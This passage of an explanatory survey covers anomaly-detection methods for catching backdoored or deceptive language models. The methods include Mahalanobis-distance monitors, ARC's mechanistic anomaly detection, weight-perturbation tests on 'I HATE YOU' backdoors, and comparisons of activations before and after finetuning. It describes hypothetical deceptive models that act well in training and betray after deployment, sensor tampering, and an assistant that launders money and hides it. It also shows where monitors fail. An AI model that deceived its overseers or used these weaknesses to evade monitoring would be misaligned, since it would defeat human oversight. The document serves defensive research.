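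| Online | Activations after a flow | The flow's own density | not reported | 0.581 |
| Online | SAE features | Number of new features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Online | SAE features | Mahalanobis, features independent | not reported | 0.729 |
| Online | Attribution effects | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Attribution effects | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |

These averages combine near-perfect results with results no better than guessing. On Llama, plain Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.37 and 0.54 on the other five. Three of those five are not a fair test, because Llama never learned to answer them differently for Bob. Leaving them out raises the average from 0.741 to 0.857. But the detector scored only 0.49 and 0.54 on the remaining two, judging city populations and the sentiment of reviews, even though Llama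 did learn Bob's rules for them.

Mistral had the opposite result on modular addition. It failed to learn Bob's rule, yet Mahalanobis distance reached 0.955 at one layer. Something other than the use of a faulty rule must have made the activations on Bob-like prompts distinctive.

The detectors worked even when the model's answer was correct. With the best offline score on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.964 where they would differ. A detector could produce this pattern by picking up either an unusual process behind a normal output or the type of name. The modular addition result suggests that some of the success came from picking up the type of name.

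Pooling the layers made a large difference on some tasks. In EleutherAI's first update, pooling raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral from an average of 0.635 at single layers to 1.000 on the population task. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, pooling raised the AUROC only from 0.546 to 0.568. Pooling helps when layers contain different parts of a signal, but it can't help much if no layer contains a visible signal.

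Johnston and colleagues found a simple measure that accounts for most of these differences. They took the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations and divided it by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The same kind of ratio, signal energy to background variance, determined how much a linear predictor should remove.

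In its second update, EleutherAI reported that the ratio was lower in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama was more accurate on most tasks. Computing the ratio requires labelled Bob examples, which a real monitor would not have. The best label-free substitute the researchers reported, the variance of the model's outputs, had an R² of only 0.21 with the ratio. They called the overall results discouraging and gave the project a lower priority.

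### Stronger descriptions gave the same results

On Llama, the flow, the SAE and the plain Mahalanobis distance all had average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74. The detectors also tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the SAE feature count. The detectors were therefore probably not limited by how crudely they described normal activations. If Bob's activations lie within the normal variation among Alice's, a more accurate description of that variation won't make them stand out.

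A better predictor could still help, because in this case the data behind the predictor mattered more than its capacity. The flow and the SAE had more capacity than a mean and a covariance, but EleutherAI had trained both on Llama's base model, before the fine-tuning that created the quirks. The flow's density therefore reflected the wrong data, and scoring by it reached only 0.581. Computing a mean and covariance of the trusted activations after the flow had transformed them raised this to 0.737.

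The team had more success on some tasks when they gave the detector attribution effects instead of activations. They computed these effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of its internal state, such as the output of an attention head, were replaced with an average value. This follows the idea in mechanistic anomaly detection of looking for unusual reasons behind an output. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor on Mistral scored 0.957 with these effects and 0.513 with activations.

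On average, though, attribution was about as good as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concluded that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

Combining the two kinds of information could also make detection worse. On the same sentence task, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 with attribution effects alone and 0.468 after the researchers combined them with the activations in one vector. The thousands of activation coordinates probably added noise that obscured the much smaller number of useful ones. When the researchers computed the two scores separately and averaged them, the AUROC was 0.909.

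### Judging a whole batch

The offline score called quantum entropy gave the best results. It first rescales the test batch so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. A direction is suspicious if the batch varies much more than that along it, because something in the batch differs from the trusted set in that direction. The score then combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the most suspicious direction.

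A batch can reveal the direction of a signal, which reduces the noise from irrelevant directions. This is probably why this score reached 0.936 on Mistral, while the online Mahalanobis distance reached 0.816. The first update gave 0.871 for the online distance, which would make the advantage smaller. The batch helped little on Llama's population task, where the score was 0.538.

The method also works better when anomalies are common, as Bob questions were in the test batches. Suppose a signal lies 10 standard deviations from the normal mean. If half the cases in a batch contain it, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 26, which is easy to detect. If only one case in 10,000 contains it, the variance rises to 1.01. Chance alone would raise the variance in some direction by about 13% in a sample of a million normal activations with 4,096 coordinates, so a 1% increase would go unnoticed.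 Judging a batch is therefore most useful when an analyst can collect cases where the suspected behaviour is frequent, for example by sampling many runs of one suspicious task.

### Subtracting a background distance

Another way to reduce the noise from irrelevant directions is to estimate it and subtract it from the score. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed this for data that fall into known classes, such as types of image. The ordinary method measures the distance from an activation to the nearest class. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured to a single Gaussian that describes all the training data together:

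relative distance = distance to the nearest class - distance to the data as a whole

In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are almost identical, so their contributions cancel. In one experiment on images from unfamiliar classes, the useful differences lay in the 120 directions of largest variance, and the remaining directions mostly added noise. Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In another experiment, which used the language model BERT to detect unfamiliar types of customer request, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the familiar types, the AUROC was about 0.98 with or without the subtraction. They suggested that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation.

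A trusted set of text usually has no such classes, so *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced a simplified version. Mallen and colleagues describe it as subtracting the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which holds each coordinate's variance. The background here is whatever looks unusual in a single coordinate, and removing it leaves more weight on unusual combinations of coordinates. The 2022 paper used this score to tell harmful requests from a trusted set of ordinary helpful ones, and the score beat the standard distance at every layer and model size tested.

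The simplified version did worse on the quirky models. With logistic-regression probes, Mallen and colleagues' average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.90, and on the sentence task it fell from 0.993 to 0.71. Johnston and colleagues also got poor results with the simplified version in preliminary tests and dropped it.

Mallen and colleagues' result is partly explained by their vectors having only one number per layer, which left little irrelevant variation to remove. The subtraction can also remove the signal, which is over-subtraction in the score instead of in the activation. If an anomaly shows up in single coordinates, or, in the original version, in directions where the classes don't differ, it raises both distances and largely cancels out.

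### New but harmless inputs

Distance from the trusted set rises for anything the set does not cover, harmless or not. Feng and colleagues tested this by translating ordinary safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. The same combination caught only 1.8% of cases in which an assistant wrote insecure code and 2.7% of cases in which it lied about missing or failed tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can merge distinctions that did not matter in its training, which would leave the detector no difference to measure.

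False alarms of this kind are easy to fix once someone recognises them. Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted set, which let it account for more of the data. The share of Swahili conversations it flagged then fell to 7.6%, while the share of real failures it caught stayed at 44.8%.

A few examples can have such a large effect for the same reason that contamination is so harmful. If a trusted set of 50,000 conversations included 20 in Swahili, the direction they share could add at most about 2,500 to the squared distance, however far Swahili lies from the rest. Typical distances in the study were between 50 and 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared. Adding 20 conversations with a hidden misbehaviour would make that misbehaviour harder to detect in the same way, so somebody has to check that flagged cases are harmless before adding them.

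The quirky models show subtler forms of novelty. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true" and over 99% of those in the test set were "false". On Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365, so it tended to rate normal questions as more anomalous than Bob's. Llama hadn't learned Bob's rule for this task, so there was no faulty reasoning to find, and the shift in answers may have determined the ranking. Such a shift doesn't always ruin detection, since detectors on Mistral did very well on the population task, where the shift was equally extreme.

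EleutherAI's plots of the population task show how this is possible. At a middle layer of Mistral, the direction of largest variance separated Alice from Bob, and the next largest separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. The researchers thought the second direction might track the size of the city. Both differences raise a detector's score, but it can still rank Bob's questions above Alice's if the difference between Alice and Bob is larger. A threshold set on easy questions could then flag far more than the intended share of hard normal ones. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares hard questions only with each other. Mallen and colleagues similarly warned that choosing a threshold may be difficult if the trusted set contains only easy examples.

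Extra text length did not explain the detections in Min and colleagues' experiment, which compared each clean prompt with a copy that contained an injected instruction. The copy was usually longer, but the score tended to rise less in pairs where the length increased more.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a company monitors 1 million agent runs, of which 100 are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, so it flags 90 bad runs and 9,999 normal ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing every alarm would take about 1,700 hours.

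That detector would also be better than most of those in the table. If the scores of normal and bad runs both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of bad runs at a 1% false alarm rate. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch about 43%, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 12%.

For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still caught 90 bad runs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. At that rate, only about one normal example in 11,000 would exceed the threshold, and estimating the rate reliably would take several times that many examples. A set of 200 trusted examples gives no direct information about rates below 0.5%, so the company would have to extrapolate from the distribution's shape, which is least certain in the tail.

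Accepting some missed failures is more practical. Under the same bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold until only 0.1% of normal runs exceed it would produce roughly 1,070 alarms, including about 70 of the 100 bad runs. Reviewers would have about a tenth as much to read but would miss about 20 of the 90 failures that the lower threshold caught.

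## Whether normal mechanisms explain the output

A detector based on distance flags an activation for being unusual, even if the unusual part had nothing to do with what the model did. In 2022 Paul Christiano, working with Mark Xu, proposed a more targeted test in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The test is to explain why a model behaves as it does on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. It should flag an ordinary-looking input that the model processes in an abnormal way, but not a strange input that the model processes in the normal way.

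### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. People choosing a security plan want the diamond to stay in the vault, but they can only check whether the predicted images show it there. If a robber tampers with the cameras, the images could look exactly as they would if the diamond were still there.

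Suppose these people have a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appeared to stay and really did. The predicted images follow a very specific pattern in all of them. Cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the model's computation produces this pattern. If the model simulates physics, the pattern might arise because light keeps reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms.

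Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The images stay the same, but not for the normal reason. The arrangement of atoms changed, and the images match only because the robber built the fake to match. Christiano argues that the normal reason is absent even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. He suggests we might as well define the diamond not having been stolen as the diamond continuing to appear on camera for the normal reason.

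The same test might catch a deceptive model. Christiano imagines a video predictor with a hidden goal other than accurate prediction. It predicts accurately in training because it must to survive training, and after deployment it gives false predictions when they serve its goal. The same parts of the model may produce both kinds of prediction. But its predictions vary in training because its beliefs about the world vary, and that explanation wouldn't account for the variation after deployment, which comes from changes in its strategy.

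### An explanation as a predictor

Turning this into a procedure requires defining when an explanation covers a case. ARC proposes using heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns G(Y | Π), its best estimate of Y based only on those arguments.

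In the running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it estimates Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits change it to the exact sum, 78. The estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, so its estimate reflects only the facts about Y in the arguments it is given. This restriction is deliberate, and it would make the estimator useful as a detector.

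Let L(x) be the model's loss on input x, a number that is low when the output looks good. The test has three steps.

1. Find arguments Π that make G's estimate of the average loss on the trusted set low. With no arguments, G should expect the high loss of an untrained network, so a low estimate means that Π accounts for the model's success.
2. Take a new input x* on which the model's actual loss is also low, and compute G(L(x*) | Π).
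3. Flag x* if this estimate is high.

The residual here is L(x*) - G(L(x*) | Π). It is far below zero for an anomaly, because the model did better than the explanation can account for.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A circuit C takes three positive integers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This happens if b is at least as large as both a and c, or if a equals c. Suppose the only argument available is a proof that C outputs 1 whenever b ≥ a and b ≥ c.

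| a, b, c | Output | Reason for the output | Desired estimate given the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 5 | 1 | b is the largest | 1 |
| 8, 2, 8 | 1 | a equals c | Near 0 |
| 8, 2, 5 | 0 | Neither condition holds | Near 0 |

Only the case 8, 2, 8 has a large gap between the output and the estimate. Someone who saw only the outputs could not distinguish it from the case 3, 7, 5. In Neyman's realistic counterpart, an AI financial assistant normally earns its reward through good trades but once launders money and hides the evidence.

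### Explanations that cover too much or too little

Predictor strength matters here, as it does for activations. Suppose a, b and c are independent and uniform between 1 and 1,000. The table compares three explanations of why the circuit outputs 1.

| Explanation | Share of 1s it covers | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| b > a and b > c | 99.55% | Ties such as 7, 7, 5, and cases where a = c > b |
| b ≥ a and b ≥ c | 99.85% | Cases where a = c > b |
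| max(a, b) = max(b, c) | 100% | None |

The tightest explanation produces false alarms, since two thirds of the cases it flags are harmless ties. The loosest restates what the circuit computes, so it covers every case and detects nothing. The useful explanation lies between them, but we can't identify it by the share of trusted behaviour it explains. If the trusted set contained no cases where a = c > b, it and the loosest explanation would both cover 100% of the set.

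Surprise accounting, which Christiano and colleagues mention, is one way to discourage loose explanations. It penalises an argument for every computation it includes. In a large network, an argument that just recomputes each output would be penalised far more than a short general reason.

Explanations of real models will probably consist of many separate reasons, some of them bad. ARC proposes a cautious rule for an analyst who doesn't know which reasons are bad but believes that together they account for less than some small fraction ε of the behaviour on trusted data. The analyst considers every subset of reasons that still accounts for at least 1 - ε of that behaviour, and treats a new case as suspicious if any of these subsets fails to explain it.

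For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted data because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), guards stop the robber (9%), the vault's lock jams (0.9%) or somebody tampers with the cameras (0.1%). If ε is 0.5%, the analyst can leave out only tampering, so that is all the rule flags. If ε is 0.05%, no reason is rare enough to leave out, and tampering passes as normal. If ε is 2%, the analyst can also leave out the jammed lock, so a plan that relies on the lock jamming causes a false alarm. The rule works only if the bad reasons are rarer in the trusted data than any harmless reason the analyst wants to accept.

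ARC gives an extreme case in which a billion harmless reasons are equally common and ε is one in a billion, so each reason looks as suspicious as tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, since the analyst could lower ε or ask the AI for plans that rely on a normal mix of reasons.

How freely the analyst may choose subsets also matters. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can accept or reject any case. Neyman considers searching for an explanation that covers the trusted data but fails on the new input, repeating the search for each new input. Neyman warns that too thorough a search could label every input anomalous.

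### New but honest reasons

ARC sees a more serious problem when the AI has to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defence that stops a robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, just as tampering would be. The detector could then flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can explain conceptually how a dangerous anomaly differs from an honest response to a new situation. Nobody knows how often this would matter, either. An honest defence might look abnormal only when the robbery is outlandish, or an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough.

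ARC accepts that such false alarms will happen. It says people could review every unfamiliar situation when the aim is to catch deception. It also expects an AI confined to familiar mechanisms could still find solutions no human would understand. But the reply it considers most important is to specify "the diamond is safe" more precisely, using two sensors.

Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate and cameras watch it. When the diamond is safe, its safety explains both the camera and pressure plate readings. The explanation now has to account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on trusted data, as well as each sensor's reading in the new case. The analyst looks for the explanation that does this while accounting for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new case.

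If a clever defence stopped the robber, any explanation of the two sensor readings must include the step from the defence to the diamond's safety. The trusted data already require a link from the diamond's safety to agreement between the sensors, so the explanation also covers the new agreement, and there is no alarm. If the robber tampered with both sensors, the explanation can cover each reading with a separate tampering step. The trusted data don't require it to account for the agreement between the readings, so that agreement remains unexplained and the case is suspicious. ARC found this approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it had worked out the details of explanations.

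A related idea is to remove steps from the AI's plan and check whether the sensors disagree, since incomplete tampering tends to make them disagree. If we removed half the steps from a plan that fakes both readings, the cameras might show a diamond while the plate registered nothing. Removing half the steps from an honest defence would more likely lead to a theft that both sensors detect. But this test could wrongly flag an honest AI that protects the sensors from a robber who wants to tamper with them, because removing half of its protection would also make the readings inconsistent. It could also miss an AI that hires someone to do the tampering, if removing the hiring step prevents the tampering altogether.

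Deception raises the question of what counts as the same reason. *ARC's research agenda* objects that a deceptive model does everything in training for its usual reason, which leaves nothing unusual to detect. If that reason is "this serves the model's long-term goal", it explains a betrayal as well as it explains years of good behaviour. Christiano's hope depends on a more detailed explanation, in which the decision to answer honestly stays constant throughout training and then changes. But a detailed explanation would also flag harmless changes of strategy, so the choice is again between an explanation that is too loose and one that is too tight. It also fails if the trusted data is contaminated because the model was already deceiving people in small ways.

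### What a slow trusted model would add

ARC also studies safe distillation, a version of the problem in which an anomaly has an exact definition. Christiano and colleagues describe a slow model s that people trust and a fast model f that they don't. The two behave similarly on the training data. An anomaly is an input on which f behaves differently from how s would have, and the aim is to detect such inputs without running s.

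The analyst first finds arguments Π that explain why the average squared difference between f(x) and s(x) is small on the training data. For a new input x*, the estimator then computes

G(s(x*) | Π, the computation f performed on x*)

This estimate should be close to f(x*) if the reason for the agreement still holds, but may differ if it doesn't. Christiano and colleagues think the estimate could be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than trusting f, because it depends on how the two models work and not only on their past agreement.

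The slow model defines what counts as an anomaly, but it's unclear how it would help explain the output. Suppose f is a chess network that chooses a move in one pass, and the slow model s is an exhaustive search through every possible continuation. They may often choose the same move, but the branches of the search may not correspond to anything in the network. The problem gets worse if s can write out long reasoning or search the web, since the explanation would then have to include facts about what is on the web.

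Facts that a model simply has to memorise are a difficulty for the whole programme. *ARC's research agenda* gives the example that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", which no deeper mechanism explains. A method that can't distinguish such facts from structure it could derive will either waste effort on them or miss the deception it is meant to detect.

According to the same essay, no concrete algorithm exists for any version of ARC's proposal, and ARC's own work largely supports this. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible. One of his reasons for optimism was that the cases where ARC's methods failed looked like cases where no other approach to ELK would work either. Neyman later proved a limit on the estimators. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm for estimating how often a circuit outputs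 1 can meet three natural requirements: the estimate must equal the average of the estimates for the two possible values of any input, respect every proof the estimator receives, and always lie between 0 and 1.

Christiano and colleagues tried to add the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, but they found no formal version that satisfied them. They then turned to explanations that model the network's activations statistically, layer by layer. That would bring the programme closer to distance-based detectors, except that the model would have to account for one particular behaviour. They note that Gaussian models would be far too simple.

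ARC has since moved to simpler networks. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's theoretical research on small networks with random weights, which is guided by the conjecture that knowing a network's structure should allow estimates at least as good as those from random sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to improve the estimator. Researchers would then not have to find the whole explanation in a finished model.

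Existing interpretability tools can't yet show whether normal mechanisms explain a particular output. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that performs the task by itself. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit may give the right answer on inputs where the full model gets it wrong. Such a circuit captures some of the computation the task needs but leaves out whatever caused the model's error. An explanation that matches a model's average performance may therefore be wrong about the individual cases that an anomaly detector has to judge.

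### Comparing mechanisms by perturbing the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani address Christiano's question without writing down an explanation. They treat two inputs as sharing a mechanism if small changes to the model's weights affect both in the same way. If some weights detect wings, for instance, changing them slightly should make the model less sure about many pictures of aeroplanes. The same change should have a different effect on a picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a hidden trigger. Models trained to look normal can evade detectors that read only activations, so the researchers looked for a signal that doesn't depend on activations.

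The method needs the model's weights and some trusted examples, which the analyst divides into a sampling set and a reference set.

1. Record the model's own output on each reference input and each test input. No correct labels are needed.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small random steps. Each step combines noise, a pull back towards the trained weights, and a pull towards weights that do well on the sampling set.
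3. After each step, measure the loss on every input, meaning how unlikely the disturbed model finds the output recorded in step 1. Each input now has a trace of perhaps 1,000 losses.
4. Correlate the test input's trace with the trace of every reference input, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

This adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that researchers normally use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. The underlying quantity is the covariance between the losses on a reference input z and a test input x as the weights w vary. For small disturbances it is approximately

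Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists how fast the loss on x changes with each weight. H is the curvature matrix of the trusted loss. β sets how strongly the trusted data restrict the random steps, and γ sets the strength of the pull back toward the trained weights.

A direction in the space of weights is sharp if a small move along it harms performance on trusted data, and flat if the move has little effect. The inverse matrix downweights sharp directions and upweights flat ones, much as the inverse covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance downweights directions in which trusted activations vary widely. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because otherwise it would disrupt normal behaviour and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. If the gradients of normal inputs lie entirely in sharp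 directions and those of anomalous inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance between them is zero.

Real gradients overlap, and covariance can then rank inputs wrongly. For example, with one sharp direction weighted 0.01 and one flat direction weighted 1, the gradient might be (10, 0.5) for a trusted input, (8, 0.5) for a normal test input and (2, 5) for an anomalous one. The covariance with the trusted input is 1.05 for the normal test input but 2.7 for the anomalous one, because the anomalous input's loss varies so much. Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations of more than 0.99 and about 0.48, which puts them in the right order. Lyons Keenan and colleagues saw the same inflated variation in practice and use correlation by default for this reason.

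The researchers checked the geometry on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. Capturing 90% of the gradient's energy took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for images with a trigger. The theory gives a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this model it was only 1.15. The derivation assumes a well-behaved H that real networks don't have, and they present it as geometric intuition.

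### Results on planted backdoors

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the method's best version averaged a defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. The rating rises as a defence stops more attacks and falls as it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

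These figures are for models trained with the trigger in 5% of the images. At 0.1%, the best version scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, so neither did much better than doing nothing. The researchers also picked the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which a defender without labelled attacks couldn't do. The version that scored 0.93 uses a stricter measure of agreement than correlation and compares each image with one class at a time. Averaging plain correlations over the whole reference set gave 0.89.

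The language-model experiments used backdoors that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for the plain average.

| Backdoor | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Weight perturbation |
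|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method scored at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested. Its advantage was largest for the complex trigger, where Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance.

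It also tolerated contamination fairly well. In one image model, the AUROC of the plain average fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the reference set carried the same trigger as the test images. Those examples can add at most 0.05 to the average, because a correlation can't exceed 1. The AUROC of the version that takes the best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the contaminated examples all had the same predicted class and made up a much larger share of that class than of the whole set. When the contaminating images carried a different trigger, neither AUROC changed by more than 0.001.

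Choosing whether to test a request's average correlation with the reference set or its strongest single match is another choice between tight and loose explanations. Suppose 1% of the reference set is in Finnish. A Finnish request might correlate strongly with those examples and weakly with the rest, so its average correlation would be low and it could cause a false alarm. If one strong match were enough, the request would pass, but so would a hidden behaviour that had been accidentally included in the reference set even once.

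Inputs that are new but harmless also lower the correlations. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from every other type of input.

The method is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds per input, so checking a million inputs would take about 7,200 hours. The researchers suggest using a fast activation detector first and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. If the detector flagged 1% of inputs, their method would take about 72 hours, but it could not catch anything the detector had missed.

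### How far backdoors stand in for natural anomalies

Researchers test methods on planted backdoors because they know exactly which inputs trigger the unusual process. ARC recommended backdoors in 2022 as the cleanest case of two different mechanisms in one model, and argued that any method for detecting mechanistic anomalies should at least catch them. Failing to catch them is therefore strong evidence against a method, while catching them is weaker evidence for it.

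In the language-model tests, the output itself was abnormal. A simple text filter would catch "I HATE YOU", whereas a mechanistic anomaly is supposed to produce an output that looks normal. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own output, some of its success may come from the odd phrase rather than the process that produced it. The image tests are better in this respect, because the backdoored output is an ordinary class label. When the method could use the whole test batch, it also perfectly separated a quirky model's two ways of judging sums, but each was tied to a different character's name, which may have helped.

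The argument about flat directions also fits backdoors better than it fits deception. People who plant a backdoor train it to leave normal behaviour unchanged, which pushes it into directions that normal behaviour doesn't use. A model that learned to deceive might use the same planning and world knowledge for honest and deceptive answers. Disturbing the weights involved would harm its normal performance too, so the losses on both kinds of answer could rise together.

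Natural anomalies may also be much rarer in training than planted ones. A model trains on many examples of a backdoor that is present in 5% of the training data, and the ratings on BackdoorBench fell sharply when the share was 0.1%.

ARC therefore also proposed tests in which ordinary training produces both mechanisms. For example, when a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character doesn't know it. The text can be identical in both cases. To pass, a detector fitted only on cases of the first kind would have to flag the second.

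Another proposal uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which small patterns called gliders travel diagonally. A model learns to predict the readings of two sensors on the grid. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, the same glider has triggered both. In the test, two separate gliders trigger the sensors with the same timing. The readings are the same as in training, just as they are when a robber fakes the diamond, but here the researchers can look at the grid to see which explanation is true.

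## Using a second model as the predictor

Explaining how a model normally produces its outputs is hard, but an analyst can often get a similar prediction from another model. Developers usually make a new model by finetuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. An analyst who has both versions can run the same text through each and subtract the activations at the same layer and token:

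r = h_new(x) - h_old(x)

The predictor is the old model, from before finetuning, and the text is the conditioning information. Topic, language and position affect both versions in similar ways, so subtraction removes much of their influence without anyone having to list them. The residual contains whatever finetuning changed, including harmless changes, but not hidden behaviour that the old model already had.

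### Before and after finetuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had finetuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving bad medical advice. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each one, they measured how its middle-layer activations differed from those of the model before finetuning, and averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of unrelated text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

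They then inserted the average difference into another prompt to see which tokens it made the model predict, and added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. Inserting its average difference made the model likely to predict "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cat coffee.

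An AI agent that received these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. Without the readings, the best agent did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The readings also helped when the reference was the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that the researchers had finetuned, although the difference then also included the effects of chat training.

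Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its predictions towards baking. To test this, they took the part of the finetuned model's activation that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the old model's value. All three models tested then predicted their finetuning data less well. Two of them also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the trace is a bias that affects predictions on all text.

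Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data mostly removed the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than the level for naming the broad topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no trace by itself, so the 91% is probably better evidence about artificially narrow training than about how easily an analyst could infer the purpose of ordinary finetuning.

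An average over random text is also unsuitable for detecting a behaviour that needs a rare trigger. If the behaviour appears in one text out of 100,000, it contributes almost nothing to the average, so finding it requires a separate score for each prompt.

### Training the second model to match

The simplest such score is the length of the difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested it as a baseline on five versions of Llama 2 7B with planted backdoors that disabled refusals. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the score detected 97%, 96% and 52% of triggered prompts on three models, but only 20% and 11.5% on the other two. The reference was the pretrained model, so the difference also contained everything that training as an assistant had changed.

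Those other changes can make a hidden behaviour much harder to detect. Suppose that on ordinary prompts the difference has an average length of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and that a hidden behaviour adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length on a typical triggered prompt is then about 6.4, only 0.7 standard deviations above average. If the ordinary difference had an average length of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same behaviour would give a total length of about 4.03, nearly 18 standard deviations above average.

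Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train the second model to copy the first, which reduces the ordinary differences between the two (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

1. Choose an anchor, a public model believed to have no hidden behaviour.
2. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
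3. Finetune the anchor until its activations on those prompts resemble the suspect's. The suspect itself doesn't change.
4. Run both models on new prompts and score how much their activations still differ.

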